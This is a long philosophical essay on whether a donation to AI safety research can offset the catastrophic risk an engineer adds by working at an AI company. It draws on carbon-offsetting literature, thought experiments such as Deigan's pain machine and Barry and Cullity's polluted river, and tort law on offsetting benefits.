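John and colleagues give up the first claim. They hold that Nikita's flight remains wrong, although once she has flown she may be obliged to pay for the trees. They suspect that people confuse this obligation with permission to fly. They also point out that offsetting looks bad even for fairly minor wrongs, since donating to an anti-bullying charity afterwards doesn't make it permissible to punch a colleague in the face.

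Giving up the third claim seems more promising than they allow. They object that it would be absurd if donating $10,000 to workplace safety could cancel breaking a colleague's arm, while donating millions could not cancel a very slightly worse break. That is absurd because the required donation jumps from $10,000 to infinity. But the good required could instead rise steeply as wrongs approach some limit of seriousness *L*, for instance in proportion to 1/(*L* − *s*) for a wrong of seriousness *s*. There would still be a sharp line at *L*, but wrongs just below it would already require more good than anyone could do.

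### Which side of the limit the engineer is on

If there is such a limit, the engineer's position depends on how we measure seriousness. For each person alive, the work adds a one-in-a-million chance of death a year, which is much nearer to the paper cut than to murder. But it also adds 8,000 expected deaths a year, compared with the six people in Marvin's fire. John and colleagues estimate that a return flight from London to Bangkok causes 0.0009 expected deaths this century, so a year of the engineer's work causes about as many expected deaths as nine million such flights.

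Expected deaths cannot fully explain which harms can be offset. If nine million passengers may each offset a flight, it would be odd to forbid an airline to offset all of them at once, even though the combined expected deaths are far higher. And punching a colleague seems harder to offset than flying, although the punch is much less likely to kill anyone. A better explanation is that offsetting the punch would benefit only other people, not the colleague who was hurt.

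John and colleagues use a case to test whether restoring everyone's chances is enough. Carolina, a mercenary, fires several bullets almost straight up so that they will land on a crowd of civilians half a minute later. She then regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd, with no idea who will pick it up. Each civilian's chance of dying returns to what it was before she fired, but she has clearly acted wrongly, and they think the same would be true with a crowd of ten billion.

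The engineer differs from Carolina in more than intention. Carolina's bullets will hit some people and her vest will protect somebody else, so she trades one person's life for another's. The engineer makes no such trade, because the catastrophe would kill everybody if it happened. The dilemma concerns good acts that help people other than the victims, so it may not apply to the engineer. It would apply to someone whose work made one limited disaster more likely, such as an AI-assisted attack on one city, and whose donation made a disaster elsewhere less likely.

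### A comparison with the law of damages

American courts also consider who receives a benefit when they decide how much a wrongdoer must pay. *Offsetting Benefits* (Porat and Posner 2014) discusses section 920 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law on suing for harm. Under this rule, a court reduces damages, to the extent that is fair, if the wrongful conduct also benefited the same interest of the victim that it harmed. A surgeon who performs a painful ear operation without permission may owe less if the operation spares the patient later pain. But someone who falsely accuses a soft-drink seller of murder doesn't owe less if the publicity increases sales, because the lie harmed the seller's reputation and benefited the business.

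Benefits to other people usually do not reduce what a wrongdoer owes the victim. A driver who injures a pedestrian while rushing a heart-attack patient to hospital cannot deduct the value of the patient's life from what the driver owes the pedestrian. When a prisoner murdered another prisoner, a federal court refused to subtract the money the government saved on the victim's food and shelter from the cost of the funeral. The person who murders one stranger and rescues two would get no reduction either.

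The engineer's donation does better on this test because it benefits the people the work endangers and serves the same interest, staying alive. But section 920 covers only benefits that come from the wrongful conduct itself, and the donation is a separate act. The rule also concerns how much a wrongdoer owes, so even if the amount were reduced to zero, that would not show that the conduct was permissible.

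Courts sometimes consider benefits to others when deciding whether conduct was wrongful in the first place. In one case that Porat and Posner cite, a telephone company hurt a customer with a loud noise on the line. The court found no negligence because the noise came from precautions that protected bystanders from electrocution. The company could not simply choose to keep the protection without the noise, whereas the engineer can quit the job and still donate.

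Porat and Posner criticize the same-interest rule, which they say courts apply inconsistently. They would generally make wrongdoers pay for the net harm to society, so someone whose act harms one person by 100 and benefits another by 80 would pay 20. This is closer to what the engineer hopes for, but it too concerns a single act with both good and bad effects.

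## Adding and removing weights on a pain machine: when an increase in harm is cancelled

Broome and MacAskill hold that people who fully offset their carbon emissions do no harm. Deigan thinks such people may well act permissibly, but uses an imaginary machine to argue that they still do harm. The machine's evil owner is about to use it to give an innocent person a mildly painful electric shock, and will do so whatever anyone else does. The machine has a scale with 7 lb of weights on it, and more weight makes the shock more painful. A bystander can add a weight at any time, but can remove one only by leaving another in exchange or paying a large fee.

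| What the bystander does | Weight when the machine goes off | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 lb | Permissible |
| Adds a 1 lb weight | 8 lb | Wrong |
| Adds a 1 lb weight and takes off a 2 lb weight | 6 lb | Permissible |
| Adds a red 1 lb weight and takes off a blue 1 lb weight | 7 lb | Permissible |

Doing nothing is acceptable because the fee is large and paying it would make little difference to the victim. Adding a weight just to be rid of it is clearly wrong. Yet the bystanders in the last two rows also add a weight to the scale. In the equal swap, the bystander does so only because they prefer blue to red, and the victim gets the same shock they would have received anyway. Deigan thinks the victim has no more to complain about than if the bystander had done nothing.

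In a fifth case, which Deigan calls Zap Replacement, the bystander stops the owner from giving the shock and then shocks the victim at the same voltage. The victim again ends up as well off as if the bystander had stayed away, but this time the bystander seems to act wrongly. Whether a donation can cancel the engineer's work depends on whether the two together are more like swapping weights or replacing the shock.

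### Unloading your own gun and unloading someone else's

Deigan argues that taking off the blue weight does not prevent the red one from doing harm. The blue weight was on the scale before the bystander arrived, and removing it changes nothing about the red weight, which still presses on the scale, raises the voltage and makes the shock hurt more. People can make their own acts harmless in advance, for example by unloading a gun before pulling the trigger. But Deigan argues that the swap is like unloading another person's gun, which does nothing about the bullets in your own. Broome himself accepts that the carbon from a flight will do its damage even if the passenger has fully offset it.

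Deigan's second argument compares two cases. In the first case, the bystander takes off the blue weight, which drops the scale to 6 lb, and then adds the red one. In the second, the scale stood at 6 lb from the start, and a bystander adds a red weight. Everything that happens between the red weight landing and the victim feeling the shock could be exactly the same in both cases. Adding the weight clearly does harm in the second case, so Deigan infers that it does harm in the first.

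Some people will object that the swap is harmless, because an act harms someone only if they would have been better off without it, and a bystander who had kept the red weight would have left the blue one where it was. But by the same test, Zap Replacement would also be harmless if the bystander stopped the first shock only to give the second. Anyone who thinks that the swap is harmless but Zap Replacement is wrong therefore needs another way to tell the two cases apart.

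The usual exceptions to the rule against doing harm do not explain why the swap is permissible either. A doctor may amputate an unconscious patient's leg to save the patient's life, because the benefit is much greater than the harm, but may not take off the right leg to save the left one, since the patient would be no better off. The harm must also be necessary for the benefit. A doctor who amputates a leg for some private advantage, and later saves the same patient's life with an unrelated procedure, has not justified the amputation. The equal swap meets neither condition, because the victim gains nothing and the bystander could have paid the fee to lighten the scale without adding any weight. Deigan concludes that philosophers have misstated the rule against doing harm.

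An opponent of offsetting will say that the engineer is like the second doctor, who does harm for personal gain and then does some unrelated good. Deigan answers that some good acts are closely enough related to the harm to cancel it, even when they do nothing to undo the agent's own part in it.

### A recipe for offsetting

Deigan describes what the permissible cases have in common:

1. A harmful event is coming, whatever the agent does.
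2. How bad it will be depends on how much there is of some quantity at a certain time.
3. Before that time, the agent does something that increases the quantity.
4. Before that time, the agent also does something that reduces it by at least as much.

An increase in harm can also be cancelled in other ways. The bystander could add a weight and tie on a balloon that lifts just as much. In another example, someone has put 100 mg of poison in a well, and the person who drinks from it will get a headache whose severity depends on the dose. A second person adds 10 mg of poison and an enzyme that neutralises at least 10 mg. Deigan imagines that this person receives $1,000 for adding the poison and pays $950 for the enzyme, so they end up $50 richer and the headache is no worse. An engineer who earns a salary by adding to AI risk and spends part of it on reducing that risk is in much the same position.

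Zap Replacement lacks the first ingredient because, once the bystander has stopped the owner, the only shock coming is the one the bystander decides to give.

Whether the swap is permissible also depends on the fee. If taking off a weight were free, the bystander should take one off without adding another. For the engineer, the equivalent of the fee is the cost of donating while working elsewhere, which might be high for someone with few other prospects. But an engineer who could earn nearly as much outside AI could make everybody safer at little cost, so the swap is a poor model for that engineer's choice.

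### Two versions of the new rule

Deigan proposes to replace the constraint against doing harm with a constraint against increasing harm without offsetting the increase. The *conditional* version forbids people to increase a harm unless they have fully offset the increase or will do so. This requires a way to match reductions to increases. Otherwise, someone who adds two 1 lb weights and removes only one could use that removal to excuse both additions. Deigan spreads the reduction over all the increases in proportion to their size. If someone adds a 1 lb weight and a 2 lb weight, then ties on a balloon that lifts 1 lb, the balloon offsets a third of a pound of the smaller weight and two thirds of a pound of the larger, which leaves 2 lb to offset.

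The *holistic* version is simpler because it doesn't require matching anything. People must only keep their total contribution to a harm from being positive. Deigan compares violating this rule to breaking a promise. Making a promise and then doing something else instead of keeping it is wrong, even if neither act is wrong by itself.

Both versions still forbid ordinary harms. Someone who punches a colleague contributes all the pain of the punch, so their contribution is positive. To offset it fully, they would have to ensure that the punch caused no pain. Donating to an anti-bullying charity doesn't affect that pain, so it cannot make the punch permissible.

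If the engineer's work and donation fit the recipe, their total contribution is zero, so both versions permit the work however heavily we weigh doing harm. If an engineer works for five years and never donates, the conditional version implies that each year's work was wrong. The holistic version implies that the engineer did wrong over the five years as a whole, though no single year's work need have been wrong. Neither version excuses an engineer who sincerely meant to donate but never did.

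Now suppose the machine has two scales, one controlling the strength of the shock and the other its length. Deigan thinks the bystander may not move weights from the strength scale to the length scale without the victim's consent, even if the longer, weaker shock is no worse overall. The final rule therefore applies separately to each *aspect* of a harm, such as a pain's intensity, its duration and how much of the body it affects.

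This restriction makes sense because people disagree about whether a short, sharp pain is worse than a long, dull one, and the victim seems the right person to decide. But it is so severe that a bystander who halved the strength of the shock and made it a second longer would break the rule, and would have to rely on the old exception for harms necessary for a much larger benefit.

### Why it matters which shock the victim gets

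Deigan admits to not having a complete justification for the new rule. One candidate is autonomy, the control over our own bodies that Quinn and Woollard appealed to. Autonomy seems to explain why swapping weights is permissible, because the victim gets exactly the shock that was coming anyway, but the same is true of the victim in Zap Replacement.

If, considered on its own, the second shock interferes with the victim, then so does the red weight. Perhaps replacing one burden with another interferes with people even when it leaves them no worse off. For example, if someone gives you a shock and then $200, you may object even if you would have been willing to make that trade. But in Zap Replacement the two shocks can be exactly alike, and it is hard to see why anyone's autonomy should depend on which of two identical shocks they get. Deigan still thinks autonomy is a promising approach, but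 says the theory needs more work.

The problem gets worse if the bystander swaps all seven weights. Every pound on the scale is now the bystander's, but the recipe still allows the swap because the owner's shock was already coming. If the bystander instead clears the scale before putting on seven new weights, there is a moment when no pain is coming, so adding the new weights looks much like giving the victim a new shock. If the order makes no difference with one weight, it is unclear why it should with seven. A defender of Deigan could point out that the owner still sets off the machine, whereas the bystander in Zap Replacement gives the shock alone, but that seems a small basis for the whole distinction. The problem matters less for the engineer, whose work and donation each change a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by only one in a million.

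### Disarming a bomb you planted

The engineer may have worked on AI for years before thinking about donating. Suppose someone has planted a bomb and can still disarm it. If they stand by while the timer runs down, they are letting their earlier act become a killing, though they are not killing anybody at that moment. In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh calls this letting oneself do harm.

The duty to prevent this seems stronger than the duty to help strangers, as Hanna's teapot case suggested, but weaker than the duty not to kill. Suppose the poisoner can reach the teapot only by driving along a narrow mountain path, and an unconscious person is lying across it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hanna's view that the poisoner may not drive over this person, even if five people are about to drink the tea. By the same reasoning, the bomber must disarm the bomb before going to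 rescue five strangers from a fire, but may not kill anyone to reach the bomb.

Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, reaches a similar view. A driver who started a runaway trolley has been thrown clear and landed next to a switch. Kamm thinks the driver, like any bystander, may turn the trolley away from five people and towards one, but that neither may stop it by toppling a man off a bridge. Similarly, in an example from the philosopher Judith Thomson, a doctor who has caused organ failure in five patients has no more right than any other doctor to save them by killing a healthy patient for organs. However, having started a threat does affect what people must do when they can stop it without hurting anyone. If toppling a rock would stop the trolley, the driver must topple it. Kamm also suggests that the driver might be allowed to give up their wealth to save their potential victims,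 even if that seriously deprived their own family, while a bystander might not be.

Donating reduces risk without hurting anyone, so an engineer who has already added to the risk seems to owe a donation and may have to make real sacrifices for it. But past work gives the engineer no special permission to add more risk. It would be a mistake to justify another year at the company by saying that the salary will pay to undo last year's risk, unless the donation also cancels the new risk. Unruh's observation supports this: people seem to find it more objectionable to start a new threat than to let one they started earlier continue.

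The philosopher Ingmar Persson thinks it may be self-indulgent to care more about the rights we violate ourselves than about equally serious violations by others. Unruh replies that when we put people at risk we wrong them, and so owe them something we do not owe strangers. Hanna had considered this reply and rejected it because it does not cover people who have not wronged anyone yet. For example, someone who will become violent while sleepwalking unless they buy expensive drugs ought to buy them, even if giving the money away would prevent more harm. Unruh answers that we also have duties to people we can foresee wronging. Someone prone to drunk driving should book a taxi before going out, even if the fare could have saved a life.

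If Unruh is right, an engineer who has to choose between donating to AI safety and donating to a charity that would save more lives for the same money may have to choose AI safety. It is unclear whether this holds when the risk is small. Unruh thinks that someone who is 75 per cent sure they put arsenic rather than sugar in the tea is permitted to go back and pour it away, even if this means leaving five strangers who have certainly swallowed arsenic to die. The engineer's one-in-a-million risk is far smaller, but it applies to eight billion people, and 8,000 expected deaths are too many to dismiss.

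### Whether the donation or the work should come first

Deigan's rule allows the two acts in either order, as long as both come before the moment that settles how bad the harm will be. Nobody knows when that moment will come for AI. An engineer who works first and donates later exposes everyone to extra risk in the meantime, and a catastrophe might happen before the donation has done any good. Donating first avoids this, although a research grant may take years to produce anything useful.

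Donating first creates a different problem. Suppose a bystander pays the large fee on Monday to take a weight off the scale, then adds a weight on Tuesday because the weight is heavy to carry. The bystander's total contribution is zero, so the holistic version permits this. Yet the victim, who was facing a 6 lb shock on Tuesday morning, seems to have a complaint. Deigan's example of removing a weight first is less troubling, because the bystander in it had to add a weight afterwards or pay the fee.

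One could defend Tuesday's bystander by saying that they merely took back their own help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports McMahan's view that someone who withdraws protection they provided merely allows harm, rather than doing it, if the protection has not yet begun to operate. But the engineer does not withdraw the donation, since the researchers keep the money and continue their project while the engineer adds to the risk in another way. Foerster's condition that people must do the good act in order to offset the bad one would at least rule out the most worrying cases, such as a philanthropist who greatly reduced AI risk years ago and now feels entitled to add some back.

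### Whether AI risk is one harm or several

On the pain machine, the shock is certain and the weights affect how much it hurts, whereas the engineer affects the chance of a catastrophe that may never happen. To apply the recipe to AI, we have to treat that chance as the quantity.

Imagine a lottery with ten million tickets, a million of them marked "catastrophe", so the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The engineer's work marks ten more. If the donation erases the marks from those same ten tickets, the engineer has in effect removed the risk they added. If it erases ten other marks, there are still a million marked tickets and everyone's chances are the same as before. This looks like the equal swap, except that the draw could land on a ticket the engineer marked, and then everybody would die because of the engineer's work. The red weight could not have had this effect, since it only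 made an already certain shock a little worse.

A defender of the engineer can reply that, before the draw, everyone faces a single 10 per cent risk that was there anyway. This reply treats the risk itself as the impending harm. Deigan uses "impending" in its ordinary sense, which does not settle whether a 10 per cent chance makes a harm impending.

The reply also assumes that all the marked tickets stand for the same catastrophe. *Three kinds of offsetting* (2018) distinguishes keeping a global quantity such as greenhouse gas unchanged from preventing a similar harm somewhere else, as when someone pollutes their local river and gives to an environmental charity. Suppose the engineer's work makes it more likely that the company's system will escape human control, and the donation makes it less likely that terrorists will use a different system to design a virus. Either disaster would kill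 everybody, so the work and the donation affect the same people. On Deigan's view, that isn't enough for the donation to cancel the added risk, because the two shocks in Zap Replacement also have the same victim and hurt equally.

Two AI companies may pose separate threats in the same way. Suppose you and a stranger have each planted a faulty bomb under a house, and each bomb has a 1 per cent chance of exploding. If you disarm the stranger's bomb and leave your own, the residents face the same risk as before you came, but you have disarmed the wrong bomb. An engineer who makes their own company's system more dangerous while paying for a campaign that slows down a rival seems to do much the same. If you and the stranger had instead packed explosive into a single bomb whose force depended on the total, you could remove the stranger's explosive instead of your own. Likewise, a donation that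 produced a control method used by every company, including the engineer's, would work like the balloon on the scale, which offsets any weight equally well.

It is hard to say how finely we should divide up catastrophes. If every difference in how a disaster unfolds makes it a different disaster, nobody can offset anything, since even swapping a red weight for a blue one slightly changes what happens. Deigan avoids this by assuming that the same shock could have been a little stronger or weaker. If all disasters involving AI count as the same one, every effective safety donation counts as an offset. A sensible middle course is to ask whether the risks have a common cause. Perhaps the danger from every company's system depends mainly on how well prepared researchers and governments are when very powerful AI arrives. If so, there is something like a single scale, and a donation that improves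 preparation can offset work that leaves less time for it.

Deigan thinks carbon offsetting may meet the conditions for cancelling an increase in harm, since climate damage plausibly depends on a single quantity, the concentration of carbon dioxide. But Deigan notes that offsetting, too, raises tricky questions about which harms count as the same.

### Speed and safeguards

The engineer's work makes powerful AI arrive sooner, while the donation improves the safeguards. The chance of catastrophe might depend on the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, just as the headache depends only on how much poison the enzyme leaves active in the well. If so, work that widens the gap and a donation that narrows it by as much would fit the recipe. They would not fit if safeguards developed for today's systems failed on the more powerful ones that the engineer helped to bring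 about, and those systems threatened a different kind of disaster, just as the enzyme would be no use against a new poison that caused blindness.

Speed may also affect when a catastrophe happens. Suppose that, besides adding one in a million to the risk, the engineer's work makes any catastrophe come one minute sooner. In the 10 per cent of cases where everyone would have died anyway, eight billion people now die a minute earlier. The expected loss is 800 million minutes, or about 1,500 years of life. A donation that cancels the added risk does not prevent this loss. If the timing of death is a separate aspect of the harm, Deigan's rule forbids the work unless the engineer also pays for something that delays catastrophe by a minute.

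But Deigan has no full account of what an aspect is, and it may be better to count years of life lost as a single aspect that both timing and probability affect. If people have 40 years left on average, the 8,000 expected deaths the donation prevents amount to 320,000 years of life. A donation half a per cent larger would then make up for the lost minute.

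## Polluting a river and cleaning it: which reductions in risk count

Barry and Cullity give an example that deals with chances directly, which makes it a better model for AI than Deigan's machine, where the shock is certain. People from an upstream town go out in motorboats that discharge a toxin, which can cause cancer in residents downstream. One trip releases 100 units, enough to cause one expected death. A boater who doesn't want to endanger anybody runs an extractor that removes 100 units from the river during the trip.

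Barry and Cullity think this boater acts permissibly, because the boating and the extracting together impose no risk. They measure the risk that a set of acts imposes by comparing two situations:

*risk imposed = expected harm given the agent's acts − expected harm in the baseline*

If the baseline is the boater staying at home, the two amounts are equal and the boater imposes no risk. But that baseline gives the wrong answer in other cases, so Barry and Cullity (2021) defend a stricter test, the Principle of Aggregate Risk-Imposition. Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* explains that, on their view, a set of acts passes only if it imposes no excessive risk by any of four baselines. Passing shows only that the acts are not wrong because of their risks. They could still be wrong for another reason, for example if the boater had promised to stay at home.

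### The four baselines

The *Standard Baseline* is what would happen if the agent did none of the acts in question. It is the baseline under which the boater with the extractor is not at fault.

Now suppose the residents pool their money and hire the boater to take 100 units out of the river. The boater does so, then goes boating, which puts 100 units back. By the Standard Baseline this imposes no risk, but the residents paid for a cleaner river and did not get one. The *Moralized Baseline* therefore includes any reduction in risk that the agent already had a duty to make.

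In a third case the boater has a neighbour, Ned, who plans to go boating without an extractor. The boater pays Ned to stay at home and goes boating instead. The river ends up as dirty as if Ned had gone, but Barry and Cullity think the boater acts wrongly. Their *Attributional Baseline* leaves out Ned's trip as well as everything the boater does, so the boater gets no credit for stopping Ned.

The *Combined Baseline* is for cases that mix these features. Imagine that the residents have hired the boater to extract 100 units, and the boater does that, pays Ned to stay at home and then goes boating. If the river holds 1,000 units at the start, the baselines give these results:

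| What the boater does | Units left in the river | Extra units: Standard | Moralized | Attributional | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boats and extracts 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boats and extracts 100 for pay | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Boats and pays Ned to stay at home | 1,100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Boats, extracts 100 for pay and pays Ned to stay at home | 1,000 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

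The boater in the last row passes the first three tests. But if the boater had done the job they took money for, and neither they nor Ned had gone boating, the river would hold only 900 units.

The engineer imposes no risk under the Standard Baseline, because the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent whether the engineer both does the work and donates or does neither. The verdict could be different under the Moralized Baseline if the engineer already owed the money, and under the Attributional Baseline if the donation works by stopping somebody else.

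### Paying someone else to stop

People can offset a risk by removing hazardous material that is already there, which Barry and Cullity call *sequestering*, or by stopping someone else from adding it, which they call *forestalling*. An air passenger sequesters by paying for trees to absorb carbon, and forestalls by buying cleaner cooking stoves for families who would otherwise burn more fuel. Forestalling can look like a very poor excuse. John and colleagues mention a parody website, CheatNet, which advised people who cheated on their partners to pay somebody else not to cheat on theirs.

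Chappell (2020), in *Who's Responsible for Offset Harms?*, defends a polluter who offsets their own dumping by preventing someone else's. In a puzzle Chappell takes from the philosopher Caspar Hare, a polluter with a barrel of toxic waste sees a neighbour about to empty a similar barrel into the river. The polluter pays the neighbour to dispose of it safely, then dumps their own barrel, which ruins a farm downstream. Chappell thinks the neighbour is responsible for the damage, because each person should have dealt with one barrel. The polluter did so by paying the neighbour, while the neighbour took on no burden. If the neighbour had not been there, the polluter would have disposed of their own barrel safely.

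Hare answered with a different example. You are floating helplessly in the ocean and a shark is approaching. Someone pulls you into their boat, then throws you back because a third person pays them $10 to do it. The shark eats you, as it would have if no boat had come. The boat's owner is clearly to blame, even though their presence left you no worse off.

Chappell agrees, but thinks this shows that we sometimes have a duty to improve a situation as well as not to make it worse. Chappell sees no such duty when the damage is slight and spread over many farms. When lives are at stake, the polluter may have to both pay off the neighbour and keep their barrel out of the river. That makes Chappell's argument better suited to carbon than to AI. The engineer's work adds only a tiny risk for each person, much like the slight damage to each farm, but it puts everyone's life at risk.

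Chappell is unsure what to say if a philanthropist would have paid off the neighbour anyway. In that case the polluter's payment makes no difference, and the river would have been clean without the polluter. Safety donations can fail in the same way. If a large foundation would have funded a research project, an engineer who pays for it first has not reduced the risk by as much as the project does. At best, the foundation has more money for its next choice, which may do less good. The engineer would then fail even the Standard Baseline.

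### How much the boater must spend

Berkey also objects to paying off Ned, but for a different reason from Barry and Cullity's. If nobody had invented an extractor, boating would be impermissible, since a pleasure trip isn't worth an expected death. If paying off Ned made the trip permissible, the boater would gain a justification from Ned's willingness to do wrong, while a boater with better-behaved neighbours would have to stay at home.

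The complaint is weaker when extractors exist. If extraction costs $100 and Ned also wants $100, the boater gains nothing from Ned's bad intentions, because they could have gone boating permissibly for the same price. Berkey thinks paying Ned is then a much less serious wrong, if it is wrong at all. If Ned will accept $50, the boater saves $50 only because Ned was going to do wrong, which seems more objectionable.

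Berkey then adds a third option. The river already holds 1,000 units, and Ned will release another 100 unless someone pays him.

| What the boater does besides boating | Cost | Units left in the river | Barry and Cullity's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts 100 units | $100 | 1,100 | Permissible |
| Pays Ned | $50 | 1,100 | Wrong |
| Pays Ned and extracts 50 units | $100 | 1,050 | Wrong |

The mixed option is no more burdensome for the boater than extraction alone, and it results in 0.5 fewer expected deaths among the residents. But the boater gets no credit for Ned, so under the Attributional Baseline they have added 100 units and removed only 50.

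Barry and Cullity could reply that the verdicts are about what the boater is responsible for. When the boater only extracts, Ned is responsible for the extra 100 units. When the boater mixes the two methods, the boater is responsible for the extra 50. Someone willing to spend $150 could extract the full 100 units and also pay Ned, which would leave 1,000 units and pass every test. This reply is consistent, but the residents would be worse off if a boater with only $100 to spend left the river dirtier to avoid being responsible for any of the extra pollution. Berkey seems right that a theory should not require the boater to do that.

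Berkey instead treats the cost of sequestering as a minimum. The boater must spend at least the $100 that full extraction would cost, and spend it on whatever combination of methods lowers the risk most. Here that means paying Ned and extracting 50 units. If no extractor exists, the boater must stay at home.

Suppose it costs the engineer $20,000 to remove a one-in-a-million risk through research on existing systems, but only $5,000 to do so through a campaign against a rival. Berkey's rule would require the engineer to spend the full $20,000 even on the campaign. If the campaign could use it all equally well, the donation would lower the risk by four in a million, and the chance of catastrophe after the work and the donation would be 9.9997 per cent. Barry and Cullity would still object, because the chance would be 9.9996 per cent without the engineer's work and without the part of the rival's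 risk that the campaign prevented.

Berkey also thinks that paying today's prices for carbon offsets is not enough. Stefánsson explains in *Should I offset or should I do more good?* that offsets are cheap partly because so few people buy them that sellers can rely on the cheapest projects. Berkey argues that if people wrongly fail to offset their luxury emissions, those who do offset should not profit from the resulting low price, and should instead spend what sequestering their emissions would cost if everyone who produced luxury emissions paid to sequester them.

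The difference could be large. Suppose twenty boaters each release 100 units of pollution. The first 1,000 units cost $1 each to extract, while the rest have sunk into the mud and cost $5 each. If only one boater cleans up, extracting 100 units costs $100. If all twenty did, the cheap units would run out halfway, and at a single market price of $5 per unit, each boater would pay $500. Berkey's rule seems to require the one conscientious boater to pay that much now, which would remove 500 units, five times what the boater released. The boater might fairly ask why they should clean up more because their neighbours don't. Berkey can answer that they pay no more than they would if everyone cleaned up. Likewise, if everyone who speeds up AI tried to offset the risk, the most promising safety projects would soon have all the money they could use. The engineer would then have to give more than it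 costs today to remove a one-in-a-million risk.

### Changing who is harmed and making someone worse off

So far the residents downstream have all used the same river, which means that cleaning it protects the same people whom polluting it endangers. Stefánsson argues that carbon offsetting does not protect the people whom the emissions endanger. We owe the duty not to harm to each person separately, so mending Beatrice's bicycle does not make up for breaking Abel's window. Like Nikita's holiday flight, a Sunday drive can change where storms strike and harm someone whom the offset does not help. This is true even if the offset comes first. Stefánsson imagines a "super baby" who offsets a lifetime of emissions but whose drive twenty years later may still cause a storm.

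Barry and Cullity reply that you can change who is harmed without worsening anyone's prospects. Suppose a lottery will harm one of a hundred people, each of whom has a numbered ball in a bag, and you shake the bag just before the draw. There is a 99 per cent chance that your shaking changes who is harmed, but each person's chance of being harmed is still one in a hundred.

They illustrate the difference with three people from the upstream town:

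- Meg goes out in a motorboat and runs an extractor in the same river.
- Peg rows, so she adds no toxin, but her oars stir the water and may change who swallows what is already there.
- Greg goes out in a motorboat on the same river as Meg but runs his extractor in a different one.

If it were wrong to change who is harmed, Peg would have acted wrongly, and so would anyone who presses the button at a pedestrian crossing, since that delays drivers and may change who has an accident later. Of the three, only Greg increases the risk to identifiable people, those who live on the first river. Barry and Cullity think a successful carbon offsetter is like Meg. Some people will suffer harms they would otherwise have escaped, but we can't say in advance that the offsetter has made any particular person more likely to be harmed.

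Barry and Cullity assess risk in advance, using the probabilities that are reasonable given the evidence an agent should know about. Someone who fires a gun in a crowded street is reckless even if a ballistics expert could have worked out that the bullet would miss. By this standard, a donation can offset the engineer's work even if the research it funds turns out to be useless, provided there was good evidence that it would help. An engineer who simply picks an estimate that suits them does not meet the standard, even if the research happens to succeed.

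Stefánsson and Willners (2023) rejected the comparison in *Why Offsetting is Not Like Shaking a Bag*. In *Another Shake of the Bag*, Barry and Cullity (2023) replied that their critics had mistaken the point of the example. They said it shows only that changing who is harmed does not prove that anyone's prospects are worse. This seems right, but it doesn't establish that real offsetters are like Meg rather than Greg.

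Timing is the main reason for doubt. If trees absorb the carbon long after a flight has released it, the passenger worsens the prospects of people who live earlier and improves those of people who live later. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* (Mintz-Woo 2024) also suggests that the delay can increase the risk. Barry and Cullity accept that there is usually a delay, but calculate that it hardly matters for carbon. They start from Broome's estimate that a lifetime of emissions shortens other people's lives by six months in total, and assume that carbon stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. If each offset works a year late, about a thousandth of the harm remains, or about four hours of life. By comparison, they estimate that fifty years of driving in the United States takes about 80 hours of life from pedestrians under twenty.

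The same calculation is much less reassuring for AI, because the danger may come within years. Suppose the risk from one year of the engineer's work is spread evenly over the following decade, and the donation would cancel it if the research it funds helped immediately. If the research takes two years to have any effect, a fifth of the added risk remains, or 1,600 expected deaths. Nobody could excuse that many deaths for the sake of convenience. The engineer could offset them by giving a quarter more, but people who die of old age in the first two years would still have borne the added risk without getting any of the protection.

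### Whether AI puts the same people at risk

Apart from the issue of delay, Stefánsson's objection would not apply to an AI catastrophe that killed everybody, for the same reason that the engineer's case differed from Carolina's. Even someone who could foresee every detail would find no group that the work exposes to the catastrophe and the donation does not protect, so the argument does not need to rely on ignorance about where a storm will strike.

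This also weakens Stefánsson's other conclusion, that people who emit should give to more effective charities instead of offsetting. Stefánsson estimates that $6,000 might offset an average American's lifetime emissions and save between six months and seven years of life. The same sum given to a malaria charity would save one or two whole lives. At the invented price of $20,000 for a one-in-a-million reduction in risk, a safety donation would prevent 8,000 expected deaths, while a malaria charity could save four to seven people with the same sum. The engineer would not have to choose between offsetting and doing more good unless safety donations achieved far less than this. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) argues that offsetting could still come first if it met at least some of the duties people owe to those they have endangered.

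Many other harms from AI would affect only some people. Fraud that uses cloned voices harms the people it deceives, and automation harms workers who lose their jobs and can't find new ones. A virus designed with the help of AI might kill mostly people who live far from a good hospital. An engineer whose work makes such harms more likely, and who gives to research on keeping AI under human control, is in Greg's position. The donation may protect a retired fraud victim from extinction, but it won't help them recover their savings. These harms don't arise in the engineer's example because it is stipulated that the work adds only to the risk of a catastrophe that kills everybody. Real work on AI may add to both kinds of risk, so cancelling the risk of extinction would leave the risk of these other harms in place.

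It may sometimes matter less whether the help goes to the people who were put at risk. Berkey, in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, imagines Jennifer, who likes to go for aimless drives in a car that gives off a mildly carcinogenic gas. She has driven five times through a wealthy neighbourhood, raising each resident's risk of cancer by about a hundredth of one per cent. For $1,000 she could remove as much gas from the neighbourhood as her car released, or she could remove the gas from a poor area where people breathe in 25 times as much of it. Berkey thinks Jennifer should help the poor area, because even with the added risk the wealthy residents are better off than they would be in a just society. But she has still wronged them, and probably owes them an apology. Berkey's argument is about where to spend the money after the driving has happened. It doesn't justify the driving,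 and it would not apply to an engineer whose work harms people who are already poor.

### Sorting safety donations

The river cases show a difference between kinds of AI safety work that people often treat as the same. The toxin is most like whatever makes an AI system dangerous, such as a flaw that lets it escape its developer's control.

| What the donation achieves | Nearest case on the river | Does it count for Barry and Cullity? |
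|---|---|---|
| Makes the engineer's own company's next system safer | Fitting a filter to the boat | Yes |
| Fixes a flaw in a system that a rival has already released | Extracting toxin from the water | Yes |
| Makes a rival's next system safer | Giving Ned a cleaner engine | No |
| Stops a rival from building its next system | Paying Ned to stay at home | No |

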